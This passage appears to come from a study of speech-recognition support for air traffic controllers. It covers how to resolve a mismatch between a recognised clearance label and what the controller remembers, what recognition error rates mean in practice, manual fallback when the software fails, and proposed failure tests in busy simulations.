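If the label and the controller's memory still disagree, the controller should ask the pilot to state the cleared level, preferably without offering the number on the screen, because a busy or unsure pilot may simply agree with it. If other traffic is close, there may be no time to ask, so the controller should give a new instruction and listen to the readback. In either case, the controller corrects the label afterwards. A pilot whose transcript differs from what they remember should ask the controller.

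This need not take much radio time. At a 2.4% error rate, a Vienna controller would get about six wrong values per run, and would remember most of the clearances well enough to correct the labels without a call. But no controller trial has tested the procedure, and the data link experiments warned pilots of the conflict in advance.

Finally, controllers have to be able to carry on when the software fails. The designs for Vienna, Frankfurt and the remote tower all kept manual entry available, which is necessary but may not be enough. Vienna controllers changed about five values per run by mouse with the software and about 224 without it. If the software failed during a busy period, they would have to make more than six entries a minute, perhaps after months of making hardly any. A control centre should therefore accept only as much traffic as its controllers could handle by hand for the time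 it takes to reduce the flow.

The Vienna team switched the software on and off during the practice run, but not during the measured runs. In the remote tower trial, an overloaded speech engine exposed controllers to unplanned partial failures. Kleinert and colleagues suggest running the Frankfurt software alongside live operations without letting it affect them. That would show how often the software fails with real traffic. To find out how well controllers cope when it fails, researchers would have to switch it off without warning in a busy simulation.
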